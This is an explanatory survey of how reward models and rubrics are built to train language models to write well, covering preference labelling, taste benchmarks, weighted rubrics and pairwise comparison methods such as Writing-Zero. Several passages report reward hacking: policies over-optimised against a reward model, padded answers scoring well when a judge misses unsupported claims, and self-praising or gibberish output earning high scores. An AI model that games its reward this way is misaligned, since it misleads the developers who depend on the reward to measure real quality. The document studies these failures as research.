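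Labellers preferred summaries copied from the source to the reference summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers worked quickly by checking whether a summary's sentences appeared in the source. The agreement rates are consistent with this. When picking the best of four Reddit summaries, two labellers agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but a labeller and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The labellers may have shared a standard that the researchers did not, although the 38% figure is uncertain by five points. The reward model had learned to predict the labellers' choices, which didn't quite match what the researchers meant by a good summary.

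Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a largely overlapping OpenAI team, then took much more care over the choices in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Before seeing a Reddit post, labellers wrote down what they understood from each summary, which brought out ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. The instructions listed six qualities roughly in order of weight, with faithfulness to the essence of the post first, clarity second and matching the post's style last.

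The team collected about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred summaries from a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. For a trained 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 65% after a correction for length.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage (how much of the important information a summary included), accuracy (whether the post supported its statements) and coherence (how easy it was to read on its own). The trained models scored higher than the supervised ones on all three, particularly coverage. The larger trained model received the top score for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries.

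The reward model was also sensitive to small changes. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, it scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred that version 84% of the time. The model was much worse at identifying improvements that shortened the text, a first sign of length bias.

The reward model predicted preferences between existing summaries well, but became unreliable when policies were trained hard against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of the model, varying the KL penalty. Light training produced summaries that people judged to be better. With harder training, people's preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, and eventually higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. Selecting summaries by ROUGE instead made quality peak sooner and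 at a lower level.

### How well models predict taste in writing

Unlike a summary, a story or a personal essay has no source that a reader can check it against. Three recent benchmarks test whether models can predict what readers prefer in such writing.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark designed to exclude easy clues about which response is better. Twenty language models wrote responses in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter removed responses with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and the researchers kept 1,800 pairs whose scores differed by at least one point, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese.

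Four standard reward models, which output only a score, picked the better text 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general-purpose language models used as judges averaged 53.9%. A generative reward model that writes out its reasoning before judging reached 81.8%.

The 81.8% is the best model's result in English. The same model reached 73.3% in Chinese, and the three generative models averaged about 65% over both languages. One of the four standard models, AceMath, is designed to score mathematics, so its poor results on poetry are unsurprising. Its English results are also identical to another model's in every genre, which suggests a copying error. Another standard model, RM-Mistral-7B, reached 62.6% in English, far above chance on 1,200 pairs. The low average therefore doesn't show that standard reward models can learn nothing about taste.

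The claim that the pairs match in length is also doubtful. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, but some of a model's success could still come from choosing the longer text.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, used upvotes to measure which stories readers preferred on a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts with their own stories. Raw vote counts were misleading because older stories have had more time to collect votes and longer stories tend to get more of them. The researchers therefore dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs with similar totals. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one, then removed further pairs until the longer story won about half the time. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Careful pairing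 mattered more than the amount of data, since small reward models trained on far larger but less carefully paired sets levelled off at 65% or 70% accuracy.

The best model trained on the cleaned pairs used the Bradley–Terry loss and agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. To test whether the reward model also worked on model-written stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the story it ranked first with the one it ranked last. The workers chose the top-ranked story 56.4% of the time, which is a small advantage for the first of 64 stories over the last. This test resembles the conditions of training a policy more closely than the one that gave 78%.

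Edits can also serve as preference data. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used paragraphs that a language model had drafted and professional writers had then improved, on the assumption that the edited version is better. They had 1,000 such pairs for training, with both versions scored for quality from 1 to 10. Their best Writing Quality Reward Model, trained on both the pairs and the scores, reached 74.3% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements, against 64.3% for the best ready-made judge, OpenAI's o3.

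That 74.3% averages five very different sets, which count equally regardless of size:

| Set in the Writing Quality benchmark | What it compares | Trained model | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Award-winning authors and model-written versions | 99.8% | 67.7% | 7.5% |
| Art or Artifice | *New Yorker* stories and model-written ones | 80.6% | 85.4% | 56.2% |
| LAMP | Model-written drafts, with and without edits | 72.6% | 41.4% | 37.8% |
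| Style Mimic | Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% | 67.5% | 47.7% |
| LM Arena | Chatbot responses, by crowd vote | 51.0% | 59.6% | 55.4% |

The trained model averages 70% when weighted by the number of pairs. Its nearly perfect result on Synthetic Mirror may not require much ability to judge writing quality, because Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, gets 100% on the same set. GPT-4o chose the award-winning author's version over the model's only 7.5% of the time, so using it as the reward would push a policy away from prose like the author's.

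A test with professional writers gives better evidence for the trained reward model. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 model-written drafts, generated 20 edited versions of each, and asked nine professional writers to rank the draft, a randomly chosen edit and the edit with the highest reward score. The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the highest-scoring edits 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's scores in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than a point. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time.

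All the ready-made judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Results for specialised models also depend heavily on the test set, so it is hard to rank the methods by their reported scores.

### Does it help to write out reasons first?

Ying and colleagues conclude that predicting taste may require explicit reasoning. In LitBench, however, adding written reasons lowered the accuracy of generative reward models from about 78% to 72%. The two studies tested this differently, and the LitBench comparison is much better controlled.

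WritingPreferenceBench compares ready-made models that differ in their starting model and training data as well as in whether they reason. The three that write out their reasoning belong to one family, but their English results range widely, at 56.8%, 62.5% and 81.8%. The lowest and highest results come from models of the same size, and the middle model does no better than RM-Mistral-7B, which outputs only a score. Among the general-purpose judges, those with extra reasoning had no consistent advantage either. Reasoning alone therefore can't explain why the best model does better than the others in its family.

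Fein and colleagues trained models on the same story pairs with and without reasons. Some models only chose between story A and story B, while others first wrote an explanation modelled on those from GPT-4.1. Adding explanations lowered accuracy, though by less in larger models, which still reached 74%. Fein and colleagues suggest that the explanations add noise. Another possibility is that the models learn GPT-4.1's mistakes, since GPT-4.1 agrees with readers' votes only 70% of the time when used as a judge.

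In the editing study, training with explanations made Llama 3.1 70B more accurate. Chakrabarty and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet explain the difference between the two versions in each pair, using explanations by professional writers as examples. Llama's accuracy was 57.6% when it was trained on pairs alone and 70.2% when the training examples also included the explanations as input, although it received no explanations during the test. Training it to write explanations gave 67.3%. A much smaller model that can read text but not generate it reached 74.3% without explanations.

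The amount of data may explain part of the conflict. With only 1,000 pairs, a model can learn from an explanation which of the many differences between two paragraphs mattered, whereas 43,827 pairs are enough for it to work this out from the choices. The kind of taste may also matter. A language model can easily name the clichés and needless explanations that an editor removes, but may have more trouble explaining why a joke did well on Reddit. To separate these possibilities, someone would have to train the same model with and without reasons on both sets, using equal numbers of pairs.

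### Whose taste does the model learn?

In the OpenAI summarisation study, the researchers used their own judgement to define a good summary and trained the labellers to agree with them. Of the 21 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, and most had a university degree. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The reward model learned how the labellers, following the researchers' instructions, judged summaries of these posts.

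LitBench reflects the taste of one forum's voters. Fein and colleagues fitted a simple model to 32 features of the stories to see what those voters favoured. They preferred stories with characters' inner thoughts, commentary on the story's own telling, and witty or darkly comic dialogue. Sustained first-person narration counted most strongly against a story, and long passages of world-building also hurt. Many readers outside the forum would disagree about the first-person narration. The researchers also acknowledge that votes depend on when a story appears and how well known its author is.

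The LitBench model did poorly on most of the Writing Quality benchmark, scoring 66.8% on Style Mimic but between 47% and 54% on the other four sets. The model trained on professional edits has the opposite weakness, scoring 51.0% on the crowd votes of LM Arena. A clash between experts and the public may not explain all of this, because the texts differ as well. LitBench consists of complete human stories, while the Writing Quality sets contain mostly model-written text, much of it in single paragraphs. Still, a developer who chose between these two reward models by comparing 78% with 74% would ignore the larger question of which readers the policy is meant to please.

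Some expert labels are based on who wrote the text, without anyone comparing it with another. In Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, the award-winning author's text is assumed to be better. Chakrabarty and colleagues later retrained their reward model with 100 paragraphs by five such authors, all marked 10, and 80 by creative writing students who had published in literary magazines, all marked 7.5. These choices are reasonable if the goal is literary prose, but they would be odd for a reward meant to improve technical instructions.

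Ying and colleagues report large differences in accuracy between genres, but some of these may be due to chance. One model was right on only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs. The published percentages suggest that the poetry set has about 11 pairs, so the model probably got two right. Someone guessing would do that badly about one time in 30, and the study has hundreds of such results.

A pattern is more convincing when many judges share it. On Chinese promotional writing, all 14 judges did worse than chance, averaging 37.5%. On English promotional writing, 12 of the 14 did better than chance, averaging 59.6% across all 14. The judges seem to share an idea of good promotional prose that the Chinese annotators disliked. Culture is one possible reason, but the comparison can't isolate it because the two languages had different annotators (seven for Chinese and four for English) and the researchers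 adapted the Chinese prompts to Chinese conventions.

### What disagreement does to the accuracy figures

If people disagree about which of two texts is better, no scorer can agree with all of them. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers made the same choice 72% of the time. A reward model could match a labeller's choice more often than that.

Suppose every labeller independently picks the more popular summary with probability $p$. Two labellers agree when both pick it or both miss it, so

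$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.72$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.83. A perfect scorer would always pick the more popular summary and would match a single labeller 83% of the time. The same agreement rate could also arise if everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest. A perfect scorer would then match a labeller only 72% of the time. Without several labels for each pair, we can't tell where between 72% and 83% the ceiling lies.

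On news summaries, the reward model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. By the same calculation, the ceiling was between 67% and 79%. The reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller could, but it may still have had up to 12 points to gain.

Combining several people's choices makes the labels more reliable. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. LitBench's labels also pool many votes, so individual quirks should affect them less. WritingPreferenceBench accepted a pair if two of its three annotators agreed on which text was better. This is a weak requirement, because two of three people must agree unless some of them give the texts equal scores. The paper doesn't report how often annotators agreed. Still, the best model's 81.8% in English shows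 that the English labels are largely predictable, so disagreement between annotators can't explain why other models scored close to 50%.

Average accuracy also tends to overstate how well a reward model will judge the drafts it sees in training. In reinforcement learning, the reward model compares several drafts by the same policy, and these are often hard to tell apart. Stiennon and colleagues found that people agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from one trained policy, and up to 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons. Their reward models agreed with people 62% of the time when both summaries came from a trained model.

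Readers sometimes disagree because they overlooked something, not because their tastes differ. The researchers in that study agreed between 65% and 80% of the time when working separately, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Ziegler and colleagues had already proposed asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it, instead of choosing between flawed ones. Readers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that the faults each of them found are real.

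## How are clarity, relevance and accuracy turned into scored criteria?

Some researchers have collected separate labels for each kind of fault, to find out what is wrong with a response as well as which response readers prefer. Others have had a judge score each response against a rubric. Both methods assess qualities such as accuracy and relevance separately before combining the results into a reward.

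### Marking faults where they occur

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark faults in answers to factual questions. The answers came from T5-large, an early Google language model, which received relevant passages with each question. Workers checked each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, each sentence for false or unverifiable statements, and the whole answer for missing information.

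Each kind of fault had its own reward model. During reinforcement learning, the policy got +1 or −1 for the relevance of each part of a sentence and for the accuracy of each full sentence, plus a completeness score at the end of the response. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

The paper illustrates this with the question of whether water boils faster at high altitudes. The sample answer first claims that it takes longer, which is relevant but false, so that sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The next sentence correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature there and gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. A preference reward model would give the whole answer one score, −0.35 in the illustration, so it wouldn't show which sentence is wrong. But with 0.3 for completeness, the separate scores add up to 0.9, so an answer that misinforms the reader still gets a positive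 total.

Models learned specific judgements more easily than overall preferences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while a model trained on the same workers' overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question, and workers agreed with each other more about specific faults than about overall preferences.

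The workers then compared the trained policies on 200 new questions. Separate rewards led to fewer irrelevant passages and factual errors than the single preference reward, which had increased irrelevance. For overall quality, the workers preferred the policy with separate rewards on 61 questions and the single-reward policy on 49, with 90 ties. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the benefit is clearer for the labelled faults than for overall quality.

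Other datasets have ratings for whole responses, which do not show where in a response the faults are. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer, for example, annotators give each response separate ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

### What the weights change

With separate scores, a developer can see what a change of weights does to the prose. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on relevance and kept the other two fixed:

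| Weight on relevance | Part-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged accurate | Completeness score | Length compared with middle row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | −24% |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | – |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | +11% |

These scores come from the reward models themselves, but 24 of the 30 examples the researchers read followed the same pattern. A heavier penalty for irrelevance made the policy's answers more direct, less reliant on the passages, and less accurate. Removing the relevance reward made answers 76% longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Copied text is usually accurate and makes an answer more complete, so the two remaining rewards did not discourage it.

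The relevance model matched the workers' labels on about 70% of sentence parts. The researchers examined 20 of its mistakes, and all involved background information, which some people had marked as relevant and others as irrelevant. Whether background helps depends on what the reader already knows, which the labels did not include.

### From labels to a rubric

Each of these reward models needs its own human labels, but an existing language model can score text against a rubric without any. In the explainer *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe notes that this lets developers change the criteria without collecting new preference data.

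People write some rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. When rubrics are used for training, a language model often writes a separate one for each prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. One criterion for a chemistry question requires the response to say that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Each criterion gets a label that sets its weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.9 for a pitfall (a likely mistake), 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional.

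The judge then reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. If $c_j$ is 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Pitfalls are faults, and a response earns points for each one it avoids. Its reward is the total weight of the desired criteria it meets and the pitfalls it avoids, divided by the sum of all weights.

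Suppose the cook at 2,000 metres asks again why her eggs are runny. The rubric gives 5 points for an accurate central claim, 3 for answering the question, 2 for defining terms and 4 for making no unsupported claim. A short answer correctly says that water boils at about 93 °C at 80 kilopascals, so the eggs cook more slowly, but it doesn't define "kilopascal". A padded answer defines it, but adds three paragraphs on the history of the barometer and claims without evidence that most mountain cooks steam their eggs.

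| Answer | Accurate (5) | Answers the question (3) | Defines terms (2) | No unsupported claim (4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12/14 = 0.86 |
| Padded, judge misses the claim | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 14/14 = 1.00 |
| Padded, judge sees the claim | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

If the judge catches the unsupported claim less than half the time, the padded answer scores higher on average. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues use the term "verifier failure" for cases where the training judge credits a criterion that other judges reject. Even a perfect judge would not deduct points for the padding, because no criterion mentions it. The developer could add a criterion for conciseness, but when the judge misses the claim, the short answer wins only if conciseness is worth more than the 2 points it lost on definitions.

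Adding up points also assigns the same reward to very different answers. An accurate account of barometers that ignores the question, defines nothing and includes an unsupported claim scores 5/14. An answer that wrongly blames the stove but addresses the question and defines its terms also scores 5/14. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) instead uses a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A network uses the text of each criterion to predict how hard the criterion is to meet and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one shared quality, but in writing they can conflict. For example, defining every term can make a one-line answer hard to find.

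Gunjal's team also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but it makes the reward harder to inspect because the rating doesn't show which criterion a response failed.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Training with rubrics raised its HealthBench score by up to 31%, in relative terms, compared with training on a judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the model may have partly learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. The gain was up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where scores depend much less on the judge.

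A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The policies trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, and the test used 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
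| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric gains about eight points, and adding both gains twelve. In the paper's table, the weakest rubric method beats a rating with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though the paper calls the difference significant. Much of the advantage seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, whether through a reference or a rubric.

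Model-written rubrics did about as well as human ones here, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. *RubricBench* (2026) compares human and model-written rubrics and finds that even the best models are considerably worse than people at choosing valid criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, human reviewers generally made the rubrics stricter, mostly by correcting criteria that were too vague or too permissive.

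The exact weights seem to have mattered little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal's team suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Confusing wording may also have contributed. The prompt for writing medical rubrics calls for pitfalls that begin "Does not mention", but the scoring scheme is designed for pitfalls that describe a fault avoided. If a judge marks such a criterion as met and the formula adds its weight, the policy earns points for the omission.

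Researchers found that a fixed rubric applied to every prompt worked less well than criteria written for each question, a discouraging result for anyone hoping to reward good writing in general. The fixed rubric had four criteria: correct information, a full answer, conciseness and practical usefulness. A judge knows what to look for when a criterion names a particular fact, but has to decide how much detail the reader needs when the criterion is "concise and to the point".

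### Rubrics for style

Style criteria are harder to tie to particular facts, but two developers have trained with them on a large scale. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built more than 10,000 rubrics for *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, a project involving China's Ant Group. Each criterion has a description, a series of score levels and a weight. The project adjusts the weighted sum of scores in several ways. For example, a veto sets the reward to zero if a response opens by praising the user's question or praises itself, and another rule limits how much extra reward the model can get from excelling on one criterion.

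After training on just over 5,000 examples, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters raised its average score across seven benchmarks from 65.3 to 70.5. It gained 4.1 points on a creative writing benchmark and 4.5 on a broader writing one. The largest gain was 13 points on Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing; without it, the average gain is 3.9 points. Huang and colleagues also collected human ratings and found that the benchmarks did not consistently reflect them.

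Training only on rubrics for creativity and empathy lowered the model's scores on two tests of following exact instructions by about 6 points each. Training only on rubrics for following instructions lowered a score for emotional intelligence by 2.2 points. The researchers reduced this conflict by training on instructions first and adding the creative tasks later.

One published rubric describes a plain narrative style with short, simple sentences and restrained emotion, and without clichés or overly polished prose. In the paper's example, the trained model answers a question about when it has felt most alive by describing a solo trek in the Alps, with the line "My body was a symphony of ache" and snowflakes that "danced like tiny stars". Few readers would call this answer plain, although the researchers describe the trained style as generally plain. The rubric also lists evocative sensory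 details, so the judge may have given credit for the imagery. Before training, the model had replied more accurately that it has no personal experiences, but the rubric has no criterion for accuracy.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI used rubrics to rank responses against each other, without adding up points. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes training in which the model writes several responses, then acts as its own judge and compares them in pairs. It applies core rubrics for general values, prescriptive rubrics against reward hacking, and rubrics that people wrote for particular kinds of instruction. The developers also kept updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, which they say improves its judgement on subjective tasks.

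Breunig quotes some of the criteria in *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better*. The one for clarity and relevance asks for a succinct response that fully addresses the user's intent, without unnecessary detail, in formats such as "brief paragraphs or compact lists". This penalises padding but also favours certain layouts. Other criteria prohibit opening compliments and any sentence that explains why the response is good. Besides using the judge to control length, Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalised any response that exceeded it during training.

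Breunig reports that K2 led a creative writing leaderboard at the time, but that ranking reflects all of K2's training and can't show how much the rubrics helped. Moonshot acknowledges that because the rules favour clarity and discourage the model from qualifying its own statements, K2 tends to sound confident even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. Removing qualifications can make a sentence easier to read but also cause it to overstate what is known.

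### Can clarity be a met-or-not criterion?

Supporters of rubrics say that rubrics make quality explicit, which is largely true for factual criteria. Any judge will read "Says that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" in nearly the same way, and a developer can check the verdict against the text. But "Explains the cause clearly" doesn't specify what counts as clear or to whom, so the judge has to decide.

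A rubric can divide clarity into parts that are easier to check, such as whether the response defines "kilopascal" or gives the answer in the first sentence. These parts are useful, but they are still proxies. Gunjal's team require that a judge can assess each criterion in isolation, while clarity depends partly on how the parts fit together. A good explanation with its sentences shuffled would still meet every criterion that checks whether a fact is present.

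Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, took their criteria from the writing prompts themselves. They paired a response to a full prompt with a response to the same prompt after removing some of its requirements for content, style, format or length. A reward model learned to score the first response higher, and the researchers then used it to train five language models. A benchmark that scores several qualities separately shows how clarity changed compared with breadth and depth:

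| Model | Clarity before and after | Breadth and depth before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.0 → 70.0 | 42.1 → 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.2 → 79.8 | 53.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.6 → 82.9 | 67.7 → 72.3 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.1 → 90.6 | 70.0 → 76.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.6 → 89.8 | 79.2 → 81.9 |

Breadth and depth improved more than clarity in every model, but clarity also started closer to the maximum of 100. The first three models closed about the same share of the gap to 100 on both qualities, so their results don't show that clarity was harder to teach. In the two models that started with the highest clarity, breadth and depth still improved, while clarity stayed about the same or fell. That would make sense if the reward model mainly learned to detect missing content.

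Rubrics don't always lead to longer answers. In *Autorubric* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on prompts with detailed instructions, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria curated by experts. The average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while responses became 33% shorter. The researchers also used these prompts to choose the best version of the model, so the score may be somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to explain such a large drop in length. Shorter responses may have done better because there are fewer places in them to break a detailed instruction. The cook's question includes no such instructions, so her rubric would need to penalise padding directly.

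Comparing responses that are already good can produce better criteria. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) recommends this because a rubric that only separates bad answers from acceptable ones cannot guide further improvement once every answer is acceptable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *RubricHub* that coarse criteria limit how much a model can learn.

Developers can also revise a rubric during training. *AMARIS* (2026) describes a system that keeps some criteria fixed and rewrites others as the policy changes. The system's instructions include a sample lesson about a criterion for wit. A policy can satisfy this criterion with sarcasm because it doesn't specify the kinder humor that whoever wrote it presumably wanted.

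## How are models trained to write when no answer can be checked?

The rubrics that worked best named particular facts, but a short story contains few facts that a rubric could require in advance. Training a model to write stories still requires a score for each draft. A judge can grade each draft on its own, or it can compare drafts and pick the better one. Several recent training methods rely on comparison, and they differ mainly in what they compare each draft with.

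### Marks and comparisons

Suppose a judge marks four drafts of a story out of 10 and gives them 7, 7, 8 and 7. The whole update depends on one point, which the judge might give to a different draft on a second reading. The judge could instead compare the drafts in pairs, which doesn't require deciding what a 7 means, and each draft's reward would be the share of the other three that it beats. If the judge can put all four in order, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the advantages are 0.5, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.5.

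Comparing drafts also prevents the policy from gaining through a trick that raises every draft's mark equally, as Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Each comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average reward in a group is always one half. When they trained a model on marks from a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's stories were not consistently better than the starting model's.

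A judge's scores can disagree with its own direct comparisons. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the starting model's stories an average score of 40.8 out of 100 and those of a model trained by comparison an average of 40.0. But when it compared stories directly, it chose the trained model's 59.2% of the time.

Comparison also discards information. *ArenaRL* (2026), a method for training agents on open-ended tasks such as travel planning, ranks $N$ responses from 0 (best) to $N-1$ and sets the reward to

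$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{rank}_i}{N-1}$$

The best of four drafts always gets a reward of 1, whether it is brilliant or just the least bad. *ArenaRL* argues for ranking because individual scores are noisy when many answers are similarly good, and may hide the real differences. But if the drafts really are equally good, their order is arbitrary and still affects the reward as much as a real difference would, much as dividing by the standard deviation inflated a difference of a tenth of a point. The reward also can't show whether the policy is improving, because the competing drafts change along with it. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) therefore warns against using the reward curve to judge whether training has converged.

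To estimate how much a policy can learn from comparisons, Motwani and colleagues ask how much better a draft is, on average, when the judge picks one of two than when chance does:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|\Delta|\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right]$$

Here $|\Delta|$ is the difference in true quality between the two drafts, and $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. If the drafts differ by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the judge is right 70% of the time, the gap is 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 0.04. Under idealised conditions, a small enough update towards the winners raises average quality in proportion to the gap. The gap is zero when all drafts are equally good or the judge does no better than guessing. It turns negative when the policy starts writing drafts with faults the judge rewards. The proof covers only one small update, so a positive gap at the start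 of training does not guarantee one later.

### A random draft as the reference

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used comparisons to train a model at Alibaba, mostly on Chinese writing tasks. They first built a generative reward model that compares two responses to a prompt. It starts from general writing principles, writes more specific ones for each pair, then writes a critique and scores each response from 0 to 10. Policy training then uses only the order of the two scores.

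To teach the reward model the format, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 1,000 pairs with known preferences, each in both orders. Claude scored the first response higher about 60% of the time and judged only about 500 pairs correctly in both orders. The team trained the reward model on those 500 pairs, then used reinforcement learning on a larger set. The model received +1 for scoring the preferred response higher and −1 for scoring it lower, with a smaller reward for a correct verdict if the margin was under two points.

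The policy was Qwen3-32B-Base, which had not been post-trained. For each prompt, it writes a group of responses, 16 in the paper's example, and the algorithm picks one at random as the reference. The reward model compares every response with the reference. Responses that win get an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1.

If the judge makes no mistakes, a response that is better than a fraction $p$ of the others beats a random reference with probability $p$. Its expected advantage is therefore $p - (1-p)$, or $2p - 1$, which is 1 for the best response, about 0 for a middling one and −1 for the worst. Comparing all 16 responses with one another would rank them in the same way but take 120 comparisons instead of 15. Using a single random reference is noisier, because mediocre responses win if the reference is weak. To limit this noise, the algorithm drops the prompt if fewer than 4 or more than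 12 of the 16 responses win.

Jia and colleagues compared the result, which they call Writing-Zero, with the same base model trained by GRPO on a scalar reward model, one that outputs only a score. They also tested a model that had learned to write from supervised examples:

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test | Mean response length | Mean length of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
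| Trained on the scalar reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Supervised examples only | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |

Self-explanation here means unneeded text in which the model justifies or praises its own response. The scalar-trained model's responses were longer by 580, and self-explanation accounts for about 360 of that.

The scalar-trained model also has the highest score on WritingBench, an automatically scored public benchmark, even though some of its responses had become largely unreadable gibberish during training. The team crossed out that score in their table.

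On pairs of cultural and creative texts, the scalar reward model picked the preferred response 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise model, which had learned from far fewer examples and whose training the team had to stop early. At 57.5% accuracy, the response that deserves to win receives an average reward of only +0.15. But random mistakes tend to cancel out over many updates, while a consistent bias towards self-explanation does not. This could explain why the model trained with the less accurate scorer wrote better, but the team changed the reward model and the algorithm together, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

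Writing-Zero's lead on the in-house test also depends on a model's judgement, because the scores come from another scalar reward model, trained on people's preferences among responses to the test prompts. The paper reports that this model agrees well with human judgement, but people did not evaluate Writing-Zero itself. They evaluated only its sibling Writing-R1, which was trained by the same method but started from a fine-tuned model. On 166 items, they rated Writing-R1 better than its starting point on 47, worse on 13 and equal on 106. Compared with a model trained from the same starting point on scalar rewards, Writing-R1 was better on 28, worse on 18 and equal on 120. The first result is good evidence that the training helped. The second could easily be due to chance, so it gives little support to the claim that comparison works better than a scalar reward.

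### A judge trained on screenwriters' choices

Another Alibaba team tested the reward model and the resulting stories more thoroughly with people. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents RLCS (Reinforcement Learning for Creative Storytelling), a framework that trains a model to continue a story from character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next.

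Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in each of more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then analysed each pair twice, swapping the order of the continuations, and the team kept the analyses only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs passed. The team trained a generative reward model on these analyses, then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on others where several leading models agreed on the better continuation.

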